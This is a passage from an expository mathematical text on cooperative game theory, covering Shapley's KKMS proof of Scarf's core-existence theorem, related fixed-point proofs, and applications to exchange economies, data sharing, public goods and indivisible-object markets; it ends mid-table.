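Shapley's 1973 proof of Scarf's theorem takes a simplex with one corner for each player, labels every point of it with one or more coalitions, and shows that some point's labels form a balanced collection. That point corresponds to a payoff vector that no coalition blocks. The proof uses no matrices. It extends two older results, Sperner's lemma and the KKM theorem, which are both easiest to follow on a triangle.

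### Sperner's lemma and the KKM theorem

Cut a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 into small triangles, so that any two of them share a whole edge, a single vertex or nothing. Then label every vertex with 1, 2 or 3. Each corner of the large triangle gets its own number, a vertex on a side gets the number at either end of that side, and an interior vertex can get any of the three. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that at least one small triangle then has all three labels.

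Suppose the cuts join the midpoints of the three sides, which gives four small triangles, and the midpoints of sides 12, 23 and 31 are labeled 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The small triangle in the middle then has all three labels. If we change the label at the midpoint of side 31 to 1, the middle triangle no longer has a 3, but the triangle at corner 3 now has all three labels.

We can prove the lemma by treating each small triangle as a room and each edge with labels 1 and 2 as a door. A room with all three labels has one door, and any other room has two doors or none. The outer doors all lie on the side between corners 1 and 2, and there is an odd number of them because the label changes an odd number of times between those corners. Suppose a walk enters through an outer door and continues as long as it can without using any door twice. It ends either in a room with all three labels or outside,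 through another outer door. The walks that end outside pair up outer doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one is left unpaired, and the walk from it ends in a room with all three labels.

The same parity argument proves Scarf's lemma. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) checks a version of it by computer, with rooms and doors built from a family of orderings instead of a triangulation.

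In 1929 Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz replaced the labels with sets. Suppose three closed sets C₁, C₂ and C₃, each assigned to a different corner, together cover the triangle. Suppose also that each set contains its corner, and that each side is covered by the two sets assigned to its ends. Then, by the KKM theorem, some point lies in all three sets. For example, if each set consists of the points at least as close to its corner as to the other two, the three sets meet at the centre. We can bend the borders between the sets, but all three will still share a point unless we leave a gap or break the rule on the sides.

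The theorem follows from Sperner's lemma. Suppose we cut the triangle into small triangles and label each vertex with a set that contains it, choosing one that Sperner's rule allows. Some small triangle then has a vertex in each of the three sets. As the cuts become finer, these triangles shrink, and some subsequence of them converges to a single point. Because the sets are closed, that point belongs to all three.

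Both results hold for a simplex of any dimension. *Covering and labeling generalizations of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem* (2025) treats the KKM theorem as equivalent to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that every continuous function from a simplex to itself maps some point to itself.

### Shapley's covering theorem

Shapley allowed the labels to be coalitions.

**KKMS theorem.** Let C(S) be a closed subset of the simplex for each coalition S. Suppose that, for every coalition T, the sets C(S) with S contained in T cover the face spanned by the corners of T. Then there is a balanced collection of coalitions whose sets C(S) have a point in common.

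In the triangle, the condition requires that C(1) contain corner 1, that C(1), C(2) and C(12) cover side 12, and that all seven sets together cover the triangle. The KKM theorem is the case where only the sets for single players are nonempty. The only balanced collection of single players contains all of them, so all their sets must have a point in common.

Shapley first proved a version of Sperner's lemma in which each vertex's label is a coalition. A vertex on side 12, for instance, can have the label 1, 2 or 12. Some small triangle then has labels that form a balanced collection. The proof again walks through doors, but with a new definition of a door. The centre of a coalition is the average of its members' corners, and the image of a small triangle is the triangle whose corners are the centres of its three labels. By the geometric test for balance, the labels are balanced exactly when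 the image contains the centre of the large triangle.

An edge is now a door if its image crosses the segment from the centre of the large triangle to the midpoint of side 12. If a room's image contains the centre, the segment starts inside the image and leaves it once, so the room has one door. Otherwise, the segment either misses the image or enters and leaves it, so the room has no doors or two. The rest of the argument is the same as before. When all labels are single players, the segment crosses an edge's image exactly when the edge's labels are 1 and 2, so the doors are the same as in the proof of Sperner's lemma.

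One difficulty is that the segment can pass through a corner of an image. This happens whenever a label is 12, because the segment ends at the centre of that coalition. Shapley avoids this by moving the centres slightly, which amounts to weighting the players unequally within each coalition. The number of balanced cells is then always odd, whereas with the original centres it can be even, though at least one balanced cell still exists. Letting the cells shrink then proves the KKMS theorem, as it did for KKM.

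### How a game produces a covering

To use the theorem, we need a covering in which each point stands for a payoff vector. We first shift each player's payoff scale so that every player gets 0 alone. Let M be larger than any payoff that a coalition can give one member while giving all its members at least 0. Shapley places the simplex in payoff space, with corner i at the vector where player i gets −nM and everyone else gets 0.

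For each point a of the simplex, let p(a) be the last vector that at least one coalition can secure as all n payoffs rise from a by the same amount. The labels of a are the coalitions that can secure p(a), and C(S) is the set of points with label S. Shapley compares this to looking down on the union of the feasible sets from far away, with C(S) as the region where V(S) reaches highest.

The pairing game from the previous section gives an example of such a covering. In each of the pairs 12, 23 and 31, the player named first gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose all three players together can only split into a pair and a single player, and let M = 3.

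| Point of the triangle | Last vector reached | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corner 1: (−9, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 9) | 1 |
| On side 12: (−5, −4, 0) | (0, 1, 5) | 1, 12 |
| Midpoint of side 12: (−4.5, −4.5, 0) | (1, 1, 5.5) | 12 |
| Centre: (−3, −3, −3) | (1, 1, 1) | 12, 23, 31 |

Every label on side 12 is a coalition drawn from players 1 and 2, as the KKMS theorem requires. On that side, player 3's coordinate starts at 0 and the other two start far below 0. By the time players 1 and 2 reach payoffs they can only just secure, player 3's coordinate is at least 5. A coalition that includes player 3 can't be a label there, because no coalition can give player 3 more than 2.

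The same argument works in general. On the face of a coalition T smaller than N, the coordinates of T's members add up to −nM, so at least one member starts below −M. That player can reach 0 alone, so all payoffs rise by more than M. Players outside T start at 0, so they end up with more than M. In a coalition that can secure p(a), each member gets at least the solo payoff of 0, because otherwise p(a) would not be the last vector on its line. By the choice of M, each member also gets less than M, so the coalition contains only members of T.

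For every point a of the simplex, no coalition blocks p(a). If a coalition could give all its members more than p(a) does, we could raise every payoff slightly and the coalition could still secure its members' new payoffs, so p(a) would not be the last vector.

The KKMS theorem gives a point a whose labels include a balanced collection, and every coalition in the collection can secure p(a). This holds for any NTU game. If the game is balanced, N can secure p(a) too. Since no coalition blocks p(a), it is in the core.

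Bludov and Musin define the *fractional core* as the set of payoff vectors that no coalition blocks and that every coalition of some balanced collection can secure. They prove that these vectors correspond one to one to the points with balanced labels in a covering built along the same diagonal lines. In the pairing game, only the centre has balanced labels, so the fractional core contains only (1, 1, 1). Every core vector belongs to the fractional core, because N by itself is a balanced collection. In the version where N can also secure (2, 0, 1), the fractional core therefore contains both (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1). In a balanced game, the core and the fractional core are the same.

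### Shapley and Vohra's proof from Kakutani's theorem

Shapley and Vohra prove that the core is nonempty using Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed point theorem instead of the KKMS theorem. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's, which concerns maps that send each point to a single point, to maps that send each point of a closed, bounded, convex set to a nonempty convex subset of that set. It requires a form of continuity: if points xᵏ approach x, and points yᵏ in their images approach y, then y must be in the image of x. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own image.

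Shapley and Vohra shift the players' utility scales so that everyone's solo payoff is positive. They choose a number q larger than any payoff a coalition can give one member while giving all its members at least 0. They define W as the set of payoff vectors that at least one coalition can secure and that have no coordinate above q. The proof uses two facts about the boundary of W.

- No vector in W is larger than a boundary vector in every coordinate.
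- If a boundary vector has no negative coordinates and gives some player 0, it gives some other player exactly q.

The first fact holds because the feasible sets are comprehensive. For the second, suppose a vector gives player j a payoff of 0 and everyone else less than q. The vector that gives j the solo payoff and everyone else q is feasible for player j alone, since a coalition's feasible set does not restrict outsiders' payoffs. This vector is in W and is larger than the original in every coordinate, so the original is not on the boundary.

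The proof then defines three maps. The letter x now denotes a point in the simplex, so its coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1. These coordinates fix the proportions of the players' payoffs.

The map f sends x to the point where the ray from the origin through x leaves W. The two facts ensure that there is only one such point and that it moves continuously with x.

The map G assigns to each x the centres of all coalitions that can secure f(x). The proof uses the convex hull of these centres, Co G(x). The map Co G is upper hemicontinuous because the feasible sets are closed and there are only finitely many coalitions.

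**The map h** takes x and a point g of the simplex, and adjusts the proportions:

hᵢ(x, g) = (xᵢ + max(gᵢ − 1/n, 0)) / (1 + Σⱼ max(gⱼ − 1/n, 0)).

If g is an average of the labels' centres, gᵢ measures how heavily player i features in the coalitions that can secure f(x). The map h raises the shares of players who feature more than average, then rescales all shares to add up to 1.

The pairing game illustrates this if we add 1 to every payoff, to make solo payoffs positive, and set q = 4. At x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the ray leaves W at (4, 2, 2). Only pair 23 can secure this vector, so G(x) contains only (0, 1/2, 1/2). The map h changes the proportions to (3/8, 5/16, 5/16), which reduces player 1's share. At x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the ray leaves W at (2, 2, 2). All three pairs can secure this vector, and their centres average to x, so the proportions stay the same.

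Kakutani's theorem applies to the combined map that sends a pair (x, g) to h(x, g) together with the set Co G(x). It gives a pair with x = h(x, g) and g in Co G(x). Writing E for the sum Σⱼ max(gⱼ − 1/n, 0), we can rearrange the first equation into

xᵢE = max(gᵢ − 1/n, 0) for every player i.

It remains to show that g is the centre of the simplex, (1/n, …, 1/n). Suppose it is not. Its coordinates add up to 1, so at least one exceeds 1/n and E is positive. The equation then gives gᵢ > 1/n for every player i with xᵢ > 0. This cannot hold for all n players, because the coordinates of g would add up to more than 1. So some player k has xₖ = 0, and f(x) gives that player 0.

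Any player i with xᵢ > 0 belongs to some coalition that can secure f(x), because gᵢ is positive. By the choice of q, that coalition gives i less than q. The players with xₖ = 0 get 0, which is also less than q. So f(x) gives 0 to one player and q to none, which contradicts the second fact. Therefore g is the centre.

The centre of the simplex thus lies in the convex hull of the labels' centres, so the coalitions that can secure f(x) are balanced. In a balanced game, N can secure f(x) too, and f(x) gives each player less than q. If a coalition could block f(x), it could also do so with payoffs below q. W would then contain a vector larger than f(x) in every coordinate, which contradicts the first fact. So f(x) is in the core.

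Shapley and Vohra point out that John Nash (1951) and Takashi Negishi (1960) used similar maps to prove that equilibria exist, Nash in noncooperative games and Negishi in competitive economies.

### What Fan's theorem simplifies

Rays from the origin label the boundary of the simplex differently from Shapley's diagonals. In the shifted pairing game, the ray through corner 1 leaves W at (4, 0, 0), where the labels are 2, 3 and 23, but Shapley's covering gives corner 1 only the label 1. With rays, a player whose share is 0 gets less than the solo payoff, so that player's own label appears. The KKMS condition excludes that label, so Shapley and Vohra cannot apply the KKMS theorem directly to their labels.

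Ky Fan's coincidence theorem of 1969 covers both cases. It gives conditions under which two set-valued maps share a value at some point. Shapley and Vohra take Co G as one map and the constant map to the centre of the simplex as the other. A shared value then means that the labels are balanced, as required. They no longer need the map h or the argument about g, and only have to check a condition where some coordinates of x are 0.

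Let K be the set of players with a share of 0 at x. In a game, each member of K can secure f(x) alone, so Co G(x) contains the centre of K, which gives every member of K the coordinate 1/|K|. This is at least 1/n, so Fan's condition holds. In a KKMS covering, some label at x contains no member of K, so its centre gives them 0, which is at most 1/n, and Fan's condition holds again. Fan's theorem also allows solo payoffs of 0, whereas the argument from Kakutani's theorem requires positive ones.

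Shapley and Vohra also prove the KKMS theorem from Kakutani's. They map x to the set of points x + c − g, where c is the centre of the simplex and g is any point of Co G(x), so x is a fixed point exactly when its labels are balanced. This map can lead out of the simplex, so they extend it to a larger simplex and show that no fixed point lies in the added part. The proof from Fan's theorem doesn't need this extension.

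Krasa and Yannelis (1994) showed in *An elementary proof of the Knaster-Kuratowski-Mazurkiewicz-Shapley Theorem* that Brouwer's theorem alone is enough. Suppose no point has balanced labels. Then at every x, a hyperplane separates the centre of the simplex from the centres of the labels at x. One can choose its direction d(x) continuously, so that each of these labels' centres lies farther along d(x) than the centre of the simplex. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a point x such that no point of the simplex lies less far along d(x) than x itself. All points on the smallest face containing x must then lie equally far along d(x). The KKMS condition supplies a label at x whose centre is on that face, so this centre lies no farther along d(x) than the centre of the simplex, a contradiction.

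Krasa and Yannelis add that the same tools prove the Gale–Nikaido–Debreu theorem, a standard result on the existence of market-clearing prices. Proving that a balanced game has a nonempty core therefore requires no more advanced mathematics than proving that a market equilibrium exists.

### What the different proofs provide

For a game with finite lists of payoffs, Scarf's algorithm finds a core vector exactly, along with the balancing weights. The proofs that use the theorems of Kakutani, Fan and Brouwer show that a core vector exists but give no procedure for finding it.

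Shapley's proof gives a procedure for finding a cell with balanced labels. The walk starts at a corner of the simplex and follows the doors through faces of different dimensions until it reaches such a cell. Each step requires the label of only one new vertex, so a computer doesn't have to store the whole triangulation. Shapley suggests cutting the simplex repeatedly through the centres of its faces. With three players, each round divides every triangle into six and shortens the longest edge by at least a third. After ten rounds there are about 60 million triangles, none with an edge longer than 1.8% of the original side, and the walk passes through only some of them.

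The walk ends at a small cell, so the answer is approximate, but the coalitions can have infinitely many options from the start. The walk can also miss solutions, because no path from outside leads to a balanced cell surrounded by vertices with a single label. Changing the order in which the players' corners enter can produce up to n! different walks, but none of them reaches such a cell.

The covering also gives a picture of the whole game. Each point of the simplex corresponds to an unblocked payoff vector, and its labels show which coalitions can secure that vector. The picture shows how the regions change when a coalition gains or loses options, and why some balanced point must remain. Bludov's *Balanced sets and homotopy invariants of covers* (2025) traces this to the boundary alone. As a point moves once around the boundary of the triangle, the centres of the labels also go once around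 the triangle's centre, so a balanced point must exist however the interior is covered. Sperner's lemma, the KKM theorem and the KKMS theorem all follow from this fact. The role of the boundary becomes important when coalitions can threaten outsiders, because threats can change the labels there.

None of these proofs requires convex feasible sets. Scarf's algorithm only compares each player's payoffs with one another. The covering proofs use a feasible set only to find where a line leaves it, which requires the set to be closed and comprehensive. The proof from Kakutani's theorem uses convex hulls of coalition centres, but it never averages payoff vectors.

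In the division game with K = 3/2, for example, cubing player 3's payoff made the feasible set of pair 13 nonconvex and moved the core vector to (1/2, 1/2, 1/8). The ray to the core vector now passes through (4/9, 4/9, 1/9) instead of the centre of the triangle. Cubing changes the shape of the covering, but corresponding payoff vectors keep the same labels, so the new point has the labels that the centre had before, namely the three pairs and N.

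### Linear duality and Scarf's theorem from one covering theorem

Bondareva proved her theorem for TU games with linear programming duality, while the proofs above use topology. In November 2026, Bludov's *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* derived both linear duality and Scarf's theorem from a single covering theorem. Bludov found the final form of the main result in discussion with the AI model GPT 6.1.

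The difficult part of proving duality for a TU game is finding a payoff vector x and balancing weights λ such that x gives every coalition at least its worth, and gives exactly its worth to every coalition with positive weight. Multiplying x(S) = v(S) by λ(S) and adding over the coalitions with positive weight then gives x(N) = Σ λ(S)v(S), so the smallest total that gives every coalition at least its worth equals the largest weighted sum of worths.

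Bludov finds the pair with a covering. Let y be a list of n numbers that add up to 0, recording only the differences between the players' payoffs. Add the same number, positive or negative, to every entry of y, choosing the smallest one that gives every coalition at least its worth. Label y with the coalitions that then receive exactly their worth. If the labels at some y are balanced, the resulting payoff vector and the balancing weights form the pair.

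The points y fill an unbounded plane rather than a simplex, so Bludov shrinks the plane into a ball whose boundary represents the directions to infinity. The proof then applies a version of the KKMS theorem for balls. *Covering and labeling generalizations of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem* recounts that Hidetoshi Komiya had already extended the theorem from simplices to polytopes. The boundary condition in the version for balls requires that, far out in any direction, only coalitions made up of the worst-paid players appear as labels. This holds in a TU game because differences between coalitions' worths become negligible when payoffs are far enough apart.

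Bludov includes NTU games by letting the bound in each inequality vary with y. For a coalition S, let r(S, y) be the total that its members receive at the point where the diagonal line through y leaves V(S). S can secure a payoff vector x with differences y exactly when x(S) ≤ r(S, y). An NTU game is like a TU game in which a coalition's worth depends on the differences between the payoffs. If r(S, y) is the same for every y, S has an ordinary worth v(S).

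The theorem needs a growth condition so that the labels far out stay the same as in the linear case. It has two parts.

- For every coalition, any upward variation in r(S, y) must grow more slowly than the distance of y from the origin. Downward variation can be as fast as one likes.
- For some group of coalitions that generates all the others, downward variation must also grow more slowly than that distance. In a game, the single players form such a group.

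Games satisfy both parts. Bludov shifts the scales so that r(S, y) is 0 whenever S is a single player, and assumes that no coalition can secure more than some fixed total. This assumption is stronger than the usual boundedness assumption, but the theorem still follows for the usual class of games, because payoff vectors that give someone less than 0 do not affect the core.

A two-player example shows why a condition like this is necessary. Player 2 demands at least 0, and player 1 demands at least 1 plus the absolute difference between the two payoffs. At the lowest level that satisfies both demands, player 1 always gets exactly what they demand and player 2 gets more than 0. Every point therefore has only the label 1, and weight on player 1 alone cannot balance the two players. Player 1's demand grows in proportion to the difference, which is just fast enough to violate the condition.

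Under the growth condition, there is a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. If N can secure every vector that all the coalitions in a balanced collection can secure, then this payoff vector is in the core. This is Scarf's theorem. With constant worths, the same result gives the fitting pair needed for linear duality, and hence the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

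The comparison also explains why balancedness is necessary only in TU games. Suppose x is in the core, with differences y. Each coalition S receives at least r(S, y), so the same addition as for TU games gives

Σ λ(S) r(S, y) ≤ x(N) = r(N, y).

In a TU game, the worths are the same for every y, so this one inequality is the Bondareva–Shapley condition. In an NTU game, the inequality restricts N only at the differences y that belong to x, while Scarf's condition also concerns all other differences. For the same reason, Bludov's extension gives a lower bound instead of the equality between the two linear programs.

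The third version of the pairing game, in which N can also secure (2, 0, 1), has a core but is not balanced. At the core vector (2, 0, 1), the differences are y = (1, −1, 0), and the pairs 12, 23 and 31 have totals of 2, 1 and 1. Weighted by one half, these sum to 2, which is less than N's total of 3. At y = (0, 0, 0), each pair has a total of 2, so the weighted sum is 3, but N's total is 0 because N cannot give all three players a positive payoff.

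## Economies with pooled resources, where balance follows from convexity

In the pairing game, we had to check balancedness one collection at a time, but in an economy where people trade goods they own, it follows from general assumptions about the goods and the traders' preferences. Scarf's 1967 paper opens with this case. A coalition can reach any payoffs its members can get by redistributing their own goods among themselves, and it cannot use anyone else's goods. Preferences are *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two bundles of goods is at least as good as the worse of the two.

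### Three traders, flour and butter

Trader 1 owns 4 kg of flour, trader 2 owns 4 kg of butter, and trader 3 owns 2 kg of each. We write a bundle as (flour, butter). Each trader's utility is the kilograms of flour times the kilograms of butter in their bundle. Alone, traders 1 and 2 each get a utility of 0, and trader 3 gets 4.

The table shows how each pair can secure the payoff vector (2, 2, 4). The last row is the average of each trader's two bundles.

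| Plan | Goods available | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 12 | (4, 4) | (2, 2), utility 4 | (2, 2), utility 4 | |
| Pair 13 | (6, 2) | (2, 1), utility 2 | | (4, 1), utility 4 |
| Pair 23 | (2, 6) | | (1, 2), utility 2 | (1, 4), utility 4 |
| Average | (6, 6) | (2, 1.5), utility 3 | (1.5, 2), utility 3 | (2.5, 2.5), utility 6.25 |

The averaged bundles add up to 6 kg of flour and 6 kg of butter, which is what the three traders own. The traders get at least the promised 2, 2 and 4. The grand coalition N can therefore secure (2, 2, 4), as balancedness requires.

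The averaged plan is not stable, because traders 1 and 2 get 3 each and could leave together and get 4 each. The core contains (4, 4, 4), where everyone holds 2 kg of each good. Traders would also reach this allocation in a market where flour and butter exchange one for one. Scarf notes that, under the usual assumptions, the payoffs of a competitive equilibrium always lie in the core. The averaging argument also shows that the core is nonempty, but without using prices.

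### The averaging argument in general

Shapley's 1972 paper proves balancedness for economies with any number of traders and goods, where traders can produce as well as exchange. Trader i starts with a bundle eᵢ and has a utility function Uᵢ. Each trader can also make one production move, which adds some goods and uses up others. The sets of possible holdings and possible productions are closed, bounded and convex. Each Uᵢ is continuous and *quasi-concave*, which means that preferences are convex, so the bundles that give at least a certain utility form a convex set.

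Suppose every coalition S in a balanced collection, with weights λ(S), can secure the payoff vector u. In the plan that S uses for this, let zᵢ(S) be trader i's final bundle and yᵢ(S) trader i's production. The members of S have only their own goods and production to work with, so

Σ zᵢ(S) = Σ (eᵢ + yᵢ(S)), adding over the members i of S.

Now give each trader the weighted average of these bundles over the coalitions that contain that trader:

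zᵢ = Σ λ(S) zᵢ(S), adding over the coalitions S that contain i.

Averaging the productions in the same way gives yᵢ. For each trader i, the weights add up to 1, so zᵢ is a weighted average of bundles that each give i at least uᵢ. Since i's utility is quasi-concave, zᵢ also gives i at least uᵢ. The production yᵢ is possible because i's set of productions is convex.

It remains to check that the traders can afford all this together. Adding zᵢ − yᵢ over all traders and grouping the terms by coalition gives

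Σᵢ (zᵢ − yᵢ) = Σ_S λ(S) Σ_{i in S} (zᵢ(S) − yᵢ(S)) = Σ_S λ(S) Σ_{i in S} eᵢ = Σᵢ eᵢ.

The last step holds because each trader's bundle eᵢ appears once for every coalition containing i, with weights that add up to 1. So N can carry out the averaged plan, u is in V(N), and the game is balanced. By Scarf's theorem, the economy has a nonempty core.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

The calculation uses ownership in its second equality, which replaces each coalition's net use of goods with what its members own. Suppose instead that any two of the three traders could seize everything. Each pair would then have (6, 6), and adding half of each pair's plan would give (9, 9), more than the (6, 6) that exists. The core would be empty, because any two traders could take whatever the third had been promised.

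The proof also assumes that traders care only about their own holdings. Trader i's average covers only the coalitions that contain i, so it doesn't account for any effect the other coalitions' plans might have on i. If the baking done by traders 2 and 3 filled trader 1's house with smoke, a plan that combined all three pairs' activities could leave trader 1 below the promised level.

When goods are divisible, the average of two bundles is also a bundle. For example, 3 kg of flour can be split in half and remain useful, but a house usually cannot.

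The last assumption is convex preferences. Without it, the core can be empty even when goods are perfectly divisible. Suppose three traders each own one unit of fuel and some money, which they value one for one. A trader needs one unit of fuel to start a machine. A second unit earns money in proportion to the amount used, up to a total of 1, and any further fuel is worthless. Two traders can put their fuel into one machine and earn 1. All three together can also earn only 1, because starting two machines would use two of their three units, leaving only one to earn money. This is the division game with K = 1, which has no stable division.

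In pair 12, trader 1 runs the machine and pays trader 2 one half. In pair 23, trader 2 runs it and pays trader 3 one half, and in pair 31, trader 3 runs it and pays trader 1 one half. Each pair gives both its members 1/2. On average, each trader has one unit of fuel and neither pays nor receives money. This average is feasible, but it is worth nothing to the traders, so the averaging argument fails.

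The instability shrinks as the number of traders grows. With n traders, a coalition can run one machine for every two members. If n is even, giving everyone 1/2 is stable. If n is odd, one unit of fuel is left over and the core is empty, but if the traders divide the total equally, no coalition can give each of its members more than an extra 1/(2n). With 101 traders that is about 0.005, so the agreement would hold if each trader lost even slightly more than that by leaving. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, proved a general result of this kind. An exchange economy with enough traders has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset, even if preferences are not convex.

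### Which games come from markets

If a group of traders leaves, the remaining traders still form an economy with the same properties. So the whole market game and all its subgames are balanced, which makes the game *totally balanced*. For games with transferable payoff, Shapley and Shubik's *On Market Games* also shows the converse, that every totally balanced game comes from some market with continuous, concave utility functions. The four-player game in the same paper has a core, but players 1, 2 and 3 have no stable division among themselves, so the game cannot come from such a market.

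One can build a market from a game by treating each player's time as a good. Each player starts with one unit of their own time, and a bundle of time is worth the most it can earn when divided among coalitions. For the division game with K = 3/2, this market reproduces the game. If K = 1, the market raises the worth of N to 3/2, the smallest value that makes the core nonempty.

A game without transferable payoff must satisfy a stronger condition than Scarf's to come from a market with concave utility functions. In *A Characterization of Polyhedral Market Games*, Billera and Bixby let each coalition in a balanced collection choose its own payoff vector, with 0 for outsiders, and require that N can secure the weighted sum of these vectors. Every game that comes from such a market satisfies this condition, and so do all its subgames. Billera and Bixby proved the converse for games whose feasible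 sets are convex with finitely many flat faces.

Quasi-concave utility is enough for Scarf's condition but not for theirs, as the flour and butter economy shows. Suppose pairs 12 and 13 give all their goods to trader 1, who gets utilities of 16 and 12, and pair 23 gives all its goods to trader 2, who gets 12. With a weight of one half on each pair, the weighted sum is (14, 6, 0). N cannot secure this vector, because the square roots of the three utilities add up to at most 6, and √14 + √6 is about 6.19. If we replace every utility with its square root, the utility functions become concave and the stronger condition holds. Scarf's condition holds on both scales, since rescaling does not affect it.

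### Data and public goods

Some resources, such as data, are not used up when people share them. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that each own a dataset and let others train models on part of it. An organisation's utility is the value of the data it gets access to, minus the cost of giving others access to its own. If the value is concave and the cost convex, the game is balanced.

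Averaging also works here, except that the fraction of its dataset that organisation i shares with organisation j is averaged only over the coalitions that contain both. Their weights add up to at most 1, so i never has to share more than the whole dataset. Song and colleagues also construct examples where only one of the two assumptions fails and no stable exchange exists. Finding a stable exchange is PPAD-hard even when both assumptions hold, but in their simulations the number of pivots in a Scarf-type algorithm grew only linearly with the number of organisations.

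An organisation in a data exchange is still unaffected by deals between others, but a public good affects everyone in the group that provides it. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* gives the example of three bus riders who each pay a $1 fare. Line A is long and serves all three, while the shorter downtown line B serves only riders 2 and 3. Rider 1 wants all $3 spent on line A, but riders 2 and 3 could leave with their $2 and run line B at high frequency.

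In the general model, each player i contributes a bundle of resources bᵢ, and a coalition S pools its members' bundles into a total b(S). A plan x ≥ 0 lists the amount of each public good, and the matrix A gives the resources needed per unit of each good. The coalition can carry out any plan that satisfies Ax ≤ b(S). Player i values a plan at vᵢ·x, a weighted sum of the amounts, and the weights can differ from player to player.

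The proof of balance uses the weighted sum of the coalitions' plans, Σ λ(S)x(S), which is feasible for the same reason as in an exchange economy. However, the entire combined plan now affects every player, including the parts from coalitions they don't belong to. Balance therefore follows if no player assigns a negative value to any plan feasible for any coalition, because the other coalitions' plans then cannot reduce what a player was promised. This condition always holds if no player dislikes any good.

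One player's dislike of one good can empty the core. Suppose three players each have one unit of budget, which buys one unit of either of two goods. Players 1 and 2 value the goods at 2/3 and 1/3 per unit, and player 3 values them at −2/3 and 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can spend their two units on good 1 and get 4/3 each. To stop them from leaving, a joint plan must give at least one of them 4/3, which takes at least one unit of good 1. That leaves at most two units for good 2, so player 3 gets at most 0 and would leave to get 1/3 alone.

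Scarf's condition fails here for the partition into {1, 2} and {3}. Adding the two groups' plans gives two units of good 1 and one of good 2, which is worth −1 to player 3. In the model, player 3 avoids good 1 by leaving, and anyone who leaves also loses the benefit of what the others build. This assumption is reasonable for a bus service that a town can withdraw, but less so for clean air or a noisy airport.

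Even when the core is nonempty, combining the coalitions' favourite plans may produce a plan outside it. Suppose two players have one unit of budget each. Each has a favourite good worth 1 per unit to them and nothing to the other, and a third good is worth 2/3 per unit to both. Buying one unit of each favourite gives each player 1. Spending both units on the third good gives each player 4/3, so the first plan is not in the core. The averaging argument proves that a stable plan exists but doesn't identify one.

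Deciding whether a given plan is in the core is co-NP-complete even in balanced games with a single resource, so there is probably no efficient general method for confirming that no coalition would block a plan. The paper tests the model on Chicago's buses. The players are the city's 77 community areas, there are 499 bus lines, and demand is estimated from 70,524 ride-hailing trips taken in one day. No area assigns a negative value to a line, so the core is nonempty. The algorithm starts from the plan that best serves a chosen goal and looks for a coalition that would block it. If it finds one, it rules out that plan and repeats the search.

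After 100 rounds, the search had still not reached the core. When the goal was to help the worst-off area, the solver kept finding coalitions that could raise every member's utility by a factor of about 1.5. When the goal was to maximize total utility, the factor was about 2. The search for stability helped the best-served quarter of riders under the first goal and hurt them under the second.

### Whole objects

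In 1974 Shapley and Scarf studied a market in which each trader owns one house and wants only one. They showed that the game is balanced, even though houses are indivisible and the convexity argument therefore doesn't apply. David Gale pointed out a simpler proof that the core is nonempty, in which everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, and the traders in each resulting cycle swap houses and leave.

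This success does not extend to traders who want more than one object. *Stable allocations in discrete economies* (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2022) gives an example with three traders who each own a left and a right shoe. Below, L1 is trader 1's left shoe and R1 is trader 1's right shoe. Each trader prefers only two other pairs to their own.

| | First choice | Second choice | Own shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
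| Trader 1 | L1, R2 | L3, R1 | L1, R1 |
| Trader 2 | L2, R3 | L2, R1 | L2, R2 |
| Trader 3 | L1, R3 | L3, R2 | L3, R3 |

If traders 1 and 2 swap right shoes, trader 1 gets their first choice and trader 2 their second. If traders 2 and 3 swap right shoes, trader 2 gets their first choice, and if traders 3 and 1 swap left shoes, trader 3 gets theirs. If a first choice has utility 2, a second choice 1 and a trader's own shoes 0, this is the pairing game. No allocation makes all three traders better off than keeping their own shoes, so this is the version with an empty core.

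Averaging the three swaps with weights of one half gives trader 1 half of each of the shoes L1, L3, R1 and R2. Over all three traders, the plan uses every shoe exactly once, so they have enough shoes to carry it out, but none of them can wear the half shoes they would receive.

### Rounding the average

In some economies, one can turn the averaged plan into a plan with whole objects. Echenique and colleagues do this when each trader considers each object acceptable or unacceptable and wants as many acceptable objects as possible. Suppose traders 1, 2 and 3 own objects a, b and c, and each finds the other two traders' objects acceptable. Any two can swap objects and secure a utility of 1 each. The averaged plan is as follows.

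| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Trader 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The six fractions form a cycle that moves alternately along rows and columns. Going around it, we add 1/2 to one entry, subtract 1/2 from the next, and so on. Every row and column keeps its total, but trader 1 now gets b, trader 2 gets c and trader 3 gets a. N can secure (1, 1, 1) with a three-way exchange that was not in any pair's plan.

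The general proof repeats this step. Each row adds up to at least the number of acceptable objects promised to that trader, and each column adds up to at most 1. As long as some trader has too few whole objects, one can shift fractions along a cycle or a path until at least one fraction becomes 0 or 1, while keeping both properties. At the end, every trader has at least the promised number of acceptable whole objects, so the game is balanced.

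A more elaborate version of the rounding covers economies with several categories of goods, such as houses, cars and boats. Each trader can use at most one object from each category, and a trader's utility is the number of categories in which they have an acceptable object. Hervé Moulin asked in 2014 whether the core of an economy with such categories could be empty.

Rounding preserves how many objects a trader gets, but not which ones. In the shoe example, it could give trader 1 the shoes L3 and R2, which that trader ranks below L1 and R1. The core can be empty even if traders don't care which shoes go together and each adds up a value for the left shoe and a value for the right one. Echenique and colleagues show this with preferences for four traders that Hideo Konishi, Thomas Quint and Jun Wako published in 2001. With these preferences, only four allocations leave all four traders at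 least as well off as they are with their own shoes.

| Who trades | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 | Trader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
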